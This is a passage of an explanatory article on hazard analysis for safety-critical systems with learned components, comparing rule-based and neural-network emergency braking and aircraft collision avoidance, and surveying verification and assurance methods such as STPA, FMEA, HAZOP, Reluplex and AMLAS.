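# Preventing accidents in safety-critical systems that learn: how hazard analysis differs from that of rule-based automation

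## Written rules, learned components and hazard analysis: the basic terms

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by the US National Academies, gives examples such as flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines, train control and reactor shutdown systems. Engineers have automated such systems for decades, in some fields with very good results. The Academies calculate that, at the 2022 accident rate, a person who flew on a commercial jet every day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

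Much of this automation is rule-based, meaning that engineers write down explicitly how the software responds to its inputs. Other engineers can read, dispute and test these rules. More recently, developers have begun adding learned components to the same machines. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data or by trial and error, such as a neural network. A learning-enabled system is a physical system in which at least one learned component affects what the system does. A car counts as one even if a neural network only picks out pedestrians in the camera image and written rules do everything else.

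Hazard analysis means finding out, before anyone is hurt, how a system could become dangerous. Engineers developed its established methods for parts that fail in known ways and software with a written specification. They disagree about how well these methods work when nobody wrote the behaviour down, and the dispute is hard to follow without a few definitions.

### Losses and hazards

The most important definitions come from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for a hazard analysis method called STPA. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. It is usually death, injury or damage, but it can also be a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information if stakeholders consider that unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment.

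Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses because designers control only part of what happens. The engineers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but they cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the location of the nearest city. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths are the loss. A release is still a hazard when the wind blows away from the city, even though it may hurt nobody.

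Leveson and Thomas treat "brake failure" and "distracted driver", which people often call hazards, as possible causes of a hazard. The hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from people and objects. Worn brake pads could cause this. So could software that works exactly as its designers intended but brakes half a second late, and an analyst who starts from "brake failure" may never consider that cause.

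### The control loop

A control loop has four parts. A controller (a person or machine) gives a command that acts on a controlled process, and feedback carries information about the process back to the controller. When a driver stops at a red light, the driver is the controller, pressure on the brake pedal is the command, the car's motion is the controlled process, and the shrinking gap to the stop line is part of the feedback.

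The controller also needs a representation of the state of the process, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. For example, an airliner's automatic brakes must come on after landing, so their control unit must detect that the aircraft has landed. Switches that sense weight on the wheels can supply this information. If the switches send the wrong signal, the control unit can give the wrong command even if the brakes are working properly.

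Missing feedback can also cause damage in less obvious ways. Leveson and Thomas retell a case from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz, in which a flight simulator's rudder pedals kept breaking although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software left out this dip, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and for longer. Adding the dip to the software was a better remedy than strengthening the pedals, which would have treated only the symptom.

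### Emergency braking with a written rule

Automatic emergency braking is a useful example because engineers can build it with either a written rule or a learned component. The US regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) defines it as a system that detects an imminent collision in or near the vehicle's path and applies the brakes by itself to avoid or soften the impact. The sensors may be cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), according to *Automatic emergency braking (AEB)* (2022) from the British standards body BSI.

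The rule-based version can be a single line: brake fully when time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) uses the same definition. A car moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 30 metres away has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

The figure of 1.5 seconds comes from the car's stopping distance. Suppose the brakes can reduce the car's speed by 8 metres per second every second. The braking distance from speed *v* with deceleration *a* is *v*²/(2*a*), which at 20 m/s is 400/16, or 25 metres. The car travels another 4 metres during the 0.2 seconds before the brakes take effect, so it needs 29 metres in all. At 20 m/s, it would cover that distance in 1.45 seconds. Rounding up to 1.5 leaves one metre to spare.

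For a stationary obstacle the general formula is *v*/2*a* plus the delay, so the right threshold depends on speed and grip:

| Speed | Deceleration | Distance needed, with 0.2 s delay | Time to collision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8 m/s² | 8.25 m | 0.83 s |
| 20 m/s | 8 m/s² | 29 m | 1.45 s |
| 30 m/s | 8 m/s² | 62.25 m | 2.08 s |
| 20 m/s | 4 m/s² (slippery road) | 54 m | 2.70 s |

With the time-to-collision threshold fixed at 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s starts to brake 45 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 17 m/s. At 10 m/s, the same rule makes the car brake earlier than it has to, which annoys drivers. In *Design of Automatic Emergency Braking Strategy Based on Dynamic Time to Collision*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues criticise the traditional rule for ignoring vehicle speed. They made the threshold depend on speed, and in hardware-in-the-loop simulation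 their version was 47.6% more successful at avoiding collisions than the traditional one.

More elaborate rules are still written rules. *Research on Vehicle AEB Control Strategy* (2024), from Wuhan University of Technology, describes a rule that combines two warnings with three strengths of braking and accounts for the slope of the road. In a simulation of a car travelling at 80 km/h down a steep hill, full braking began at a time to collision of 1.64 seconds, and the car stopped 3.37 metres short of the obstacle. The simple formula gives about 1.6 seconds for that speed on a flat road. If such a rule performs poorly, an engineer can check whether its assumption about grip, delay or speed was wrong and change that assumption.

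### Emergency braking with a learned component

In the learned version, a neural network converts camera and radar data into a braking command. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. In a simulator, the car repeatedly approaches an obstacle, and the network selects a braking command at each moment. The simulator returns a number, the reward, which is very low for a crash and somewhat low for braking too early. Over many runs, the training program adjusts the network's parameters so that the network tends to select the commands with the highest expected total reward.

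Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a brake of roughly this kind. They argued that conventional systems, most of them rule-based, cannot handle every situation on real roads. Their network is simpler because it receives the pedestrian's position relative to the car from a simulator, with a little measurement noise, instead of reading raw camera and radar data. Every tenth of a second, it receives that position and the car's speed for the last five time steps. It then estimates the total future reward from each of four actions: no braking, weak braking, medium braking and strong braking. Distant rewards count for less. The car takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate closer to a better-informed one, which is the reward actually received plus the best estimate for the next time step.

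The designers put their judgement into the reward. Chae and colleagues penalised the network for every metre per second of speed it lost, and penalised it more the further away the pedestrian was. With their weights, the penalty for losing 1 m/s is 1.7 points at a distance of 40 metres and 0.2 points at 10 metres. The penalty for a crash is 100 points plus a term that grows with the square of the speed, which they added so that the car would still slow down when it could no longer avoid the impact. At 60 km/h that term is less than 3 points, so a fast crash scores barely worse than a slow one. An engineer can identify the braking time in the written rule as its one number, 1.5, but none of the network's roughly 23,000 parameters is a braking time.

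Crashes were rare in training, so the network at first had too few examples to learn from. The team kept a separate store of collisions, which they called "trauma memory", and mixed some of them into every round of training. Performance then settled after about 2,000 runs, whereas it never settled without the store.

They then tested the trained network in 10,000 trials at each of 16 times to collision, measured when a pedestrian stepped out. It hit nobody at 1.5 seconds or more, but crashed in 0.74% of trials at 1.3 seconds, 18.85% at 1.1 seconds and 61.29% at 0.9 seconds. Chae and colleagues attributed these crashes to the car going too fast to stop even with the brakes fully on. All of this took place in a simulator, as did more recent work such as *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hafidi, De Giovanni and colleagues, 2026), whose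 learned brake also takes the driver's drowsiness into account.

### Conditions, data and updates

Neither brake is meant to work in all conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate, such as road types, speeds and weather. A self-driving car's domain might be dry motorways by day. Developers can also define a domain for the learned component alone. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies this idea to an airborne collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks.

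Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use. Chae and colleagues trained their braking network only on pedestrians who stepped out between 1.5 and 4 seconds ahead of the car, so the tests at 0.9 to 1.3 seconds were a small, deliberate case of distribution shift. The National Academies warn that engineers cannot trust a learned model on inputs its training data did not cover. A system can encounter such inputs when it leaves its operational design domain, but also when it is well inside it. For example, if the domain is city streets in daylight and nearly every pedestrian in the training images is a walking adult, a child on a scooter is within the domain but may not be covered by the training data.

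The timing of parameter changes also matters. A frozen model's parameters stay the same between approved updates, so every car with the same software version has the same network. A component learns in service if its parameters change from its own experience while it is in use. For example, a car might adjust its braking network after each near miss.

The literature does not always distinguish learning in service from the use of frozen models. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) defines learning-enabled systems as ones that use machine learning to improve continuously over time, which sounds like learning in service. But it then describes a cycle in which developers prepare data, train a model, evaluate it and deploy it, then collect new data in operation and, where appropriate, train and deploy a new model. A manufacturer can follow this cycle with models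 that are frozen while in service.

### What hazard analysis is for

Hazard analysis turns dangerous states into requirements. Leveson and Thomas begin by inverting the hazard. If the hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from people and objects, the requirement is that it must keep one. They add a second kind of requirement for when prevention fails. If the car does come too close, the system must detect this and act to prevent or limit the collision. They advise against naming a solution at this stage, since choosing one early can hide better ones.

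Later steps add detail and numbers, and these requirements often conflict. In the US standard, a car heading for a stopped vehicle at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h must avoid it without help from the driver. But braking hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, so the standard also limits false activation. In one test, a steel plate lies on the road, as it might over roadworks, and the automatic system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking. The tests take place on dry roads without rain or fog, so passing them is little evidence of how the system will perform on a wet night. New cars were to comply from September 2029, but regulators proposed in November 2026 to move the date to September 2031, as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

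No set of requirements removes all danger. The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. Analysts identify hazards first, because they cannot estimate the risk of a hazard they have missed.

Analysts draw up the list using many methods, including failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part could fail, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to the events that could cause it. According to the *STPA Primer*, every method is based on some idea of how and why accidents happen. There are four main views on how to prevent accidents in learning-enabled systems, and many projects combine several.

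One approach to the safety of a system with a learned component is to gather evidence that the component performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared domain, as Europe's aviation regulator EASA asks of AI-based systems. A second, which Leveson (2026) defends in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, treats safety as a control problem and looks for ways the whole system, including its people and organisations, could fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits. A third surrounds the learned component with simpler checks that engineers can verify and that override any command that would break a safety limit. The fourth uses statistics and accepts a system as safe enough when testing and use show that harm is sufficiently rare.

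## How hazard analysis changes when behaviour is learned from data

Replacing the 1.5-second braking rule with a neural network removes several things that hazard analysis has relied on, starting with a written statement of what the software should do. The National Academies examined the consequences in their 2025 study, which describes what was known at the end of 2024.

### Data in place of a specification

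If a written rule requires a car to brake when time to collision falls to 1.4 seconds, a tester can identify a failure to brake as an error without judging what counts as good driving. The National Academies write that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and lidar reading. The Academies conclude that designers should at least specify how much data a component needs and how the data must vary. For automatic braking, the data might need to vary in pedestrians' height, clothing and speed.

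Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness: a situation that lies between two training examples should produce a response between their two responses. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, proposes checking this directly. Take two neighbouring training inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and mix them in a proportion *α* between 0 and 1. Then find the largest value of

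|*f*(*αx*₁ + (1 − *α*)*x*₂) − (*αf*(*x*₁) + (1 − *α*)*f*(*x*₂))|

where *f* is the network's output. Suppose a network commands a deceleration of 6 m/s² for a pedestrian 20 metres away and 4 m/s² for one 24 metres away. At 22 metres it should command about 5 m/s², and a command of zero would show up as a difference of 5. The check can expose erratic behaviour even though nobody has defined correct behaviour. It cannot reveal that both training examples were wrong, and Dietterich warns that the available methods for computing the maximum may not scale.

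A learned braking system can also act unsafely when no part has failed, which standards call a functional insufficiency. Suppose the network fails to brake for a child on a scooter because its training images contained hardly any. The camera, processor and brakes all worked correctly, so an analyst who asks how each part could fail finds nothing to record. The written rule had the same weakness, since the car hit the obstacle at 30 m/s with every part working. But an engineer could calculate that shortfall from the formula before anyone built the car, whereas finding the network's weakness requires testing it on an input that triggers it.

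Some of these insufficiencies are hard to find even with many tests. The Academies mention an image classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. A braking network could similarly rely on the stripes of a zebra crossing to detect pedestrians, and it would pass every test in which pedestrians and stripes appeared together. The Academies therefore want developers to test for such spurious correlations, and say this will require better test data and better tools for explaining a network's output.

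### Tracing requirements and reviewing changes

In rule-based software, engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. They can also measure code coverage, the share of the code their tests have run, and examine the lines the tests missed. Neither practice is much help with a neural network. In a common design, each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This takes only a short loop of code, and a single test image can run all of it.

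Each test of a neural network exercises one pattern of which nodes pass on a positive number and which do not. Even a small network with 300 such nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible patterns. No particular line of code or weight corresponds to the requirement to brake for pedestrians.

Changes are harder to review for the same reason. Suppose engineers raise the braking threshold from 1.5 to 2.1 seconds for speeds above 25 m/s. A reviewer can see from the edit that the car's behaviour at 20 m/s is unchanged. If they instead retrain the network with more motorway examples, any of its roughly 23,000 parameters can change, and those parameters also determine what the car does at 20 m/s.

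In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) removed the smallest weights, 2% of the connections at a time, from a network that advises aircraft how to avoid each other. They retrained the network after each step and described the resulting changes in its advice as "sporadic and global", which they expected because a weight in an early layer can affect everything in later layers. Training on new data is a different kind of change, but it also alters weights that many outputs share, so a reviewer cannot assume that earlier test results still hold afterwards.

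### Frequent errors and unfamiliar inputs

Learned components make many more errors than safety engineers are used to. The National Academies compare an image classifier that is right 97.0% of the time with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ commonly required of safety-critical systems. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher. The comparison is rough, because the classifier's accuracy is measured per image while safety targets are often set per hour of operation, and the accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper. Still, the Academies conclude that existing machine learning methods cannot meet such requirements on their own, so the rest of the system has to compensate.

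The errors also cluster in rare cases. Training usually minimises the average error, and a rare case hardly affects an average. If one training image in 1,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, a network that gets all of those images wrong can still be 99.9% accurate. The "trauma memory" that Chae and colleagues added to their braking network was one way to address this problem. The Academies recommend dividing the domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and collecting enough data to reach a set accuracy in each. According to Dietterich, developers more often gather data from as many sources as they can, much of it collected for other purposes, and this does not guarantee good coverage of the operational design domain.

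Since errors will remain, the Academies also want components to report how uncertain they are. These reports should be calibrated, so that a component is right in 99% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 99%. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can then slow down and examine it more closely.

All this assumes that the car is inside its operational design domain, and the component that detects when it has left may itself be learned. Satellite positioning can establish whether the car is on a motorway, but recognising fog may require a camera-based classifier. This classifier will also make errors, perhaps in the same fog that impairs the braking network. Engineers can make it more sensitive, but then it will raise more false alarms.

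Detecting unfamiliar objects is harder still. Networks tend to learn only the features that their training task requires, so they can miss an object that is new in some other respect. Dietterich states that no method is guaranteed to detect every novelty. Testing offers limited reassurance because it assumes that the novelties in the test data resemble future ones. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. They call for developers to keep detecting novelties in use, collecting data on them and retraining the network.

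### What stays the same

The losses and system-level hazards do not change when behaviour is learned from data, so this part of an analysis can be reused. For example, the hazard "the car does not keep a safe distance from people and objects" describes the car, whatever software it contains.

Software does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, a written rule or a neural network with frozen weights returns the same output after ten years as on its first day. Dangerous behaviour in either is therefore normally present at release. In rule-based software, it often arises because programmers faithfully implemented requirements that were wrong or incomplete.

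TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on large airliners, is an example from aviation. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that the equipment standards for TCAS II listed only one failure condition, loss of function, and did not mention the effect of giving no advisory when another aircraft was a real threat. The FAA later added "missing" advisories to its guidance. The successors of TCAS II are a good test of the changes described so far, because engineers have built collision avoidance logic as written rules, computed tables and neural networks.

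### Written rules and computed tables in the cockpit

TCAS II detects nearby aircraft through their transponders and advises the pilots to climb or descend. Maggard describes its logic as based on rules and heuristics. Engineers can correct faults in such logic one at a time. Duncan Aviation, a maintenance company, says the changes in version 7.1 include corrections for descents through 1,000 feet above the ground and for encounters with several aircraft.

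Readable rules do not make a whole system safe. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet collided head-on over Brazil. According to Maggard, the Embraer's pilots had not noticed that their transponder and collision-avoidance system (TCAS) were not operating, so neither crew received an advisory.

For the successor, ACAS X, engineers write a model of how encounters unfold and a set of penalties, mainly for near-collisions and disruptive alerts, instead of writing the responses themselves. An optimisation method called dynamic programming then calculates a score for every possible advisory in every situation. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft.

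Julian and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu table for horizontal manoeuvres. Seven variables define a state: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table covers 120 million states and scores five advisories for each: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn left or right. In flight, the system looks up the nearest state and selects the advisory with the best score. The 600 million scores take up more than 2 GB, even after engineers cut the table to 1/180 of its original size.

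Engineers can review the model and the penalties, but the table's 600 million numbers are too many for a person to read. Because the table is finite, a computer can check every entry. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, did this for a larger set of tables, with nearly 90 million states for each of the five possible previous advisories. They converted each table into a decision diagram, a graph that merges identical branches and gives the same advisory as the table in every state. Each diagram takes between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, compared with 944 MB for the table. To test a property, such as "never advise clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead", they searched the diagram for any state that breaks it.

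### Neural networks that replace the table

The collision-avoidance system's table of scores took up two gigabytes, too much for certified avionics, so Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. A single network took up 2.4 MB and chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of states, but it ran 50 times slower. They then split the job among 45 small networks with about 11,000 parameters each. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set had 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table, partly because a penalty made the scores jump abruptly, and networks reproduce such jumps badly. The team removed the penalty from the training data and applied it afterwards with a written formula. After one more change to the training, the networks did slightly better than the table, with a near mid-air collision probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴.

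Agreement varied widely around these averages, depending on the situation. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the published networks with their tables. The networks agreed in 92% to 99% of states where the table advised "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it advised a turn. Part of this gap may arise because the networks were probably trained on a smaller version of the table than the one used in the comparison. Julian and colleagues had found 90% to 94% agreement on turns for their single large network. Even so, lower agreement on turns is what one would expect from training that rewards average accuracy, because states that require a turn are less common.

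### What verification of the networks established

A network accepts any value between the table's grid points, so checking it state by state is not enough. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (*Reluplex*, 2017) developed a way to prove statements about whole ranges of inputs. They applied it to 45 networks of 300 nodes each, which together need less than 3 MB of memory.

Reluplex starts by negating the property. To prove that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, it searches for an input with the intruder directly ahead for which "clear of conflict" gets the best score. If no such input exists, the property holds. Each node in the network either passes on its sum or outputs zero. Fixing one of these cases for every node leaves only linear equations and inequalities, which are easy to solve, but 300 nodes allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex therefore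 allows a node's output to violate this rule temporarily, repairs it, and splits the problem into two cases only when repairs keep failing. Splitting on about 10% of the nodes was often enough, because the numerical bounds then determined the cases for the rest.

Boniol and colleagues later checked versions of the same ten properties on the tables:

| Property | Networks, Katz and colleagues | Tables, Boniol and colleagues |
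|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays within a limit | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | Broken in 3 of 5 |
| 2. Similar conditions: clear of conflict never has the worst score | Proved for 1, broken in 35 | Broken in 3 of 5 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never clear of conflict | Proved for all 42 checked | Hold in all 5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | Proved for the 1 checked | Broken in 2 of 5 |
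| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 checked | Broken in 2 of 5 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: weak left or clear of conflict | Broken in the 1 checked | Holds in the 1 it applies to |
| 6, 9 and 10. Other consistency properties | Proved for the 1 checked in each case | Hold in all 5 |

The method was most useful on property 8, where the solver found a specific input for which the network's output differed from the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The proofs were slow, and property 1 alone took about 110 hours of computing. They also relied on rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues did not claim a complete guarantee.

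The violated properties in the right-hand column are a problem for anyone who treats the table as the correct answer. The comparison is not exact, since the decision diagrams store advisories without scores and Katz and colleagues checked several properties on only one network. But the violations in the tables are real, so either the table or the written property is wrong. Boniol and colleagues leave open which should be the reference. This is the old problem of wrong requirements, and it arises here in software that was not trained.

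More seriously, these properties concern a single advisory, whereas a collision results from a sequence of advisories and the motion of two aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the full sequence. They started from near-collisions and worked backwards, one second at a time, to check whether the networks' advice could have led there from a safe distance. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight ahead.

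The backward search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute of computing. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the networks' advice turned it back into that path. Random testing rarely finds such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random simulations produced about 17 near-collisions on average, and these did not include the more extreme speed combinations that the backward search found.

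Bak and Tran proved the system safe only for restricted speeds, and only after modifying it to round its inputs before they reach the networks. One proof covers aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Another covers a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. They did not run the same analysis on the original table, so it is unclear how many of the near-collisions come from the compression and how many from the table's own logic.

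Even these partial proofs depend on conditions that a camera-based brake does not meet. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of numbers. Nobody knows how to write "there is a pedestrian in this image" as a condition on pixels. The National Academies add that formal methods do not scale to large networks, which leaves developers dependent on testing. Researchers are still extending the technique. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends it to the convolutional networks common in image processing.

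### Where the systems stand in 2026

The US and Europe both still accept TCAS II version 7.1. The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa took effect in 2020, but by September 2023 nobody had applied for approval under it, according to Maggard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) opened European airspace to ACAS Xa. It requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or ACAS II version 7.1 (the European name for TCAS II). The requirement does not apply to unmanned aircraft. The FAA has begun to set standards for supporting equipment for these aircraft. Unmanned Airspace reports that the FAA's radar standards, in effect since February 2026, include functions designed to support ACAS Xu.

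The neural networks are still at the research stage. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, work with simplified, open-source versions of the system and combine each network with a small table of its known errors. The software checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The networks match at least 97% of the original data, and the error table corrects the rest. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combination is almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table and gives the same advisory at every grid point, though not necessarily between them.

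## The first view: assure the learned component itself

A neural network replaces only part of a machine. The radar, wiring and hydraulics around it can still fail in familiar ways, and engineers can still find those failures with familiar methods. Supporters of the first view therefore keep established safety engineering and extend it to the learned component. They have to find and limit its contribution to each hazard, as they do for every other part.

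Assuring the learned component itself is worth trying before anything more radical, because a component has a developer who can test it, correct it and answer for it, and auditors already know how to check the resulting documents. The approach also has a precedent in conventional software. When such software spread quickly through safety-related systems, engineers settled on the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recall this history in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* and propose assurance cases for machine learning too. EASA takes a similar position in its concept paper on machine learning, which says that assurance of the whole system still starts from requirements and that only the layers developers build by training need substantially different methods.

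### Three established methods and the braking example

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. For each part, the analyst records its function, how it could fail, why, what would follow and how anyone would notice. The table below shows one such row, transposed, for the software that decides when a car should brake. In this example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry.

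| Entry | Written rule | Learned brake |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Brake fully when time to collision falls below 1.5 s | Choose the action with the highest estimated reward |
| Failure mode | Command comes too late | Command comes too late |
| Cause | An engineer typed 1.0 instead of 1.5 | Unknown |
| Effect | Braking starts at 20 m instead of 30 m, and the car hits the lorry at 12 m/s | Anything from a harmless delay to an impact at full speed |
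| Detection | Code review, or a test with the lorry 25 m away | A test that happens to include the input that causes the delay |
| Remedy | Correct the number | Add training data, retrain and repeat earlier tests |

Only the failure mode is the same for a learned component as for a rule-based one. The analyst could write "insufficient training" as the cause, but that applies to every error a network makes, so it doesn't help to address any particular one. The effect is easy to calculate for a given delay, but nobody knows which delays will occur. The stated function is also less useful than it looks, because the network can choose the action with the highest estimated reward and still cause a collision with the lorry.

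Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with an accident, such as "the car hits the lorry", and traces it back through combinations of events. Suppose the written rule brakes if either the radar or the camera reports an obstacle. The event "no brake command" then occurs only if both sensors miss the lorry. If each misses it in one approach in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss it in one approach in a million. In the learned version, a single network processes both signals, so it can fail to brake even when both sensors are working correctly. The analyst has to add a branch for that event but has no failure rate for it.

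A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method chemical engineers developed in the 1970s, is a structured discussion among experts. The team divides the system into elements and combines each element's attributes with guide words such as "no", "less", "late" and "part of" to identify possible deviations from the design intent. For the written rule, "less braking" might mean that the car decelerates at 4 m/s² instead of 8 because the road is slippery, and hits the lorry at about 14 m/s. For the network that Chae and colleagues trained, "less braking" has no fixed meaning because weak braking is one of the network's four normal actions. Weak braking is a deviation only where stronger braking was needed, and no document lists those situations.

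### Accurate outputs that are still dangerous

Some gaps in the table can be reduced. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) start with the failure-mode column. They consider it too narrow because a learned component can contribute to a hazard without failing. They ask separately whether an output is accurate, whether it meets the requirement and whether it is safe.

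The braking rule shows why the answers can differ. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the lorry and the written rule decides when to brake. The developers call an estimate accurate if it is within 2 metres of the true distance, and the requirement allows an error of up to 5 metres. At 20 m/s, the rule has a safety margin of only one metre.

| Distance overestimated by | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Outcome |
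|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | Yes | Yes | Stops 0.5 m short |
| 1.5 m | Yes | Yes | Hits the lorry at 2.8 m/s |
| 3 m | No | Yes | Hits the lorry at 5.7 m/s |
| 6 m | No | No | Hits the lorry at 8.9 m/s |

An analyst who looks only for failures to meet the requirement would record the last row and miss two other collisions. Smith and colleagues therefore define four "hazard contribution modes", according to whether a dangerous output is accurate and whether the developers could have expected it from what they observed during validation:

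- **Expected and accurate.** A lane-keeping network correctly measures its distance to old lane markings after roadworks have moved the lane.
- **Expected with error.** Sensor errors lead the same network to place the edge of the lane further away than it is, and the car drifts out.
- **Unexpected and accurate.** A drone that learned by trial and error banks left to avoid an oncoming aircraft. The manoeuvre earns the highest reward, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right, so the drone may turn into the other's path.
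- **Unexpected with error.** A pedestrian detector with good average scores misses a person in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake.

The modes need different remedies. Developers can prevent many of the expected problems by including the known dangerous conditions in the training data, penalising them in the training objective and testing for them. For unexpected outputs, Smith and colleagues rely more on detecting and recovering from them while the system is running. They recommend using the modes alongside FMEA, and they warn that managing the component's own contribution is not enough without further layers of protection around it.

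The scheme needs a safety threshold for the component, but Smith and colleagues do not say how to derive one. Deriving it is difficult because the spare metre in the table exists only at 20 m/s on a dry road. Analysts also cannot list examples of "unexpected" outputs in advance. They can list causes, such as distribution shift and incomplete validation, and look for signs of them.

### A HAZOP for data and training

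Qi, Conmy and colleagues focus mainly on the cause column in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. A HAZOP needs a design intent, and nobody wrote one for the network's individual responses. People did have intentions when they collected and labelled images and chose the training settings, so the team extends the HAZOP to those activities.

The example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that uses cameras and a neural network to find a dock. The analysis has three levels, and the system level is close to an ordinary HAZOP. For the link from the camera to the network, the deviation "no action" leads to an erratic trajectory. A possible cause is that the sensor sends no data. A second, acoustic guidance system would reduce the danger.

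The next level covers the life cycle of the learned component. The deviation "wrong label" leads to low prediction accuracy, which Qi and colleagues call a latent hazard because it can cause harm only through the rest of the system. The cause is a human labelling error, and the remedy is to check labels for plausibility. Some guide words change meaning at this level. "Less", which in a chemical plant could mean too little of an additive, here refers to the amount of data. Qi and colleagues also add guide words such as "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last for data that an attacker has altered.

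For the learned brake, a team could combine "part of" with "data collection" and ask which road users are missing from the training images. They could then discover that the images include no children on scooters before the car encounters one. This gives the team a specific gap to correct, instead of just "insufficient training".

The third level covers the inside of the network, and its results are less convincing. One entry lists "wrong outputs" as the latent hazard, too few layers as the cause and more layers as the remedy. This is general advice about designing networks and does not identify which inputs will produce the wrong outputs. Qi and colleagues allow analysts to skip this level if they have already found and mitigated every hazard at the levels above.

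The method for linking the levels is also unfinished. The team looks for matching guide words. For example, "no localisation" in the network may explain "no action" by the vehicle. They admit that this works only in the ideal case where experts choose the same words. They also sketch a network of conditional probabilities, but its numbers are illustrative. The paper applies the method to one vehicle and does not measure whether the method finds more than an ordinary HAZOP would.

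### AMLAS: from a missed stop sign to a data set

The most complete extension is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out 17 activities in six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the learned component, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of an assurance case. Developers can return to an earlier stage if they find a problem in a later one.

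Paterson and colleagues work through an example in which a self-driving car uses a neural network to find stop signs in video. The hazard analysis of the whole car comes first. A missed sign could send the car into a junction at speed, so the analysts decide how many misses are tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many stop signs the car will pass, how many video frames will show each one and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably. This leads to three requirements for the detector:

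- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1% per frame.
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

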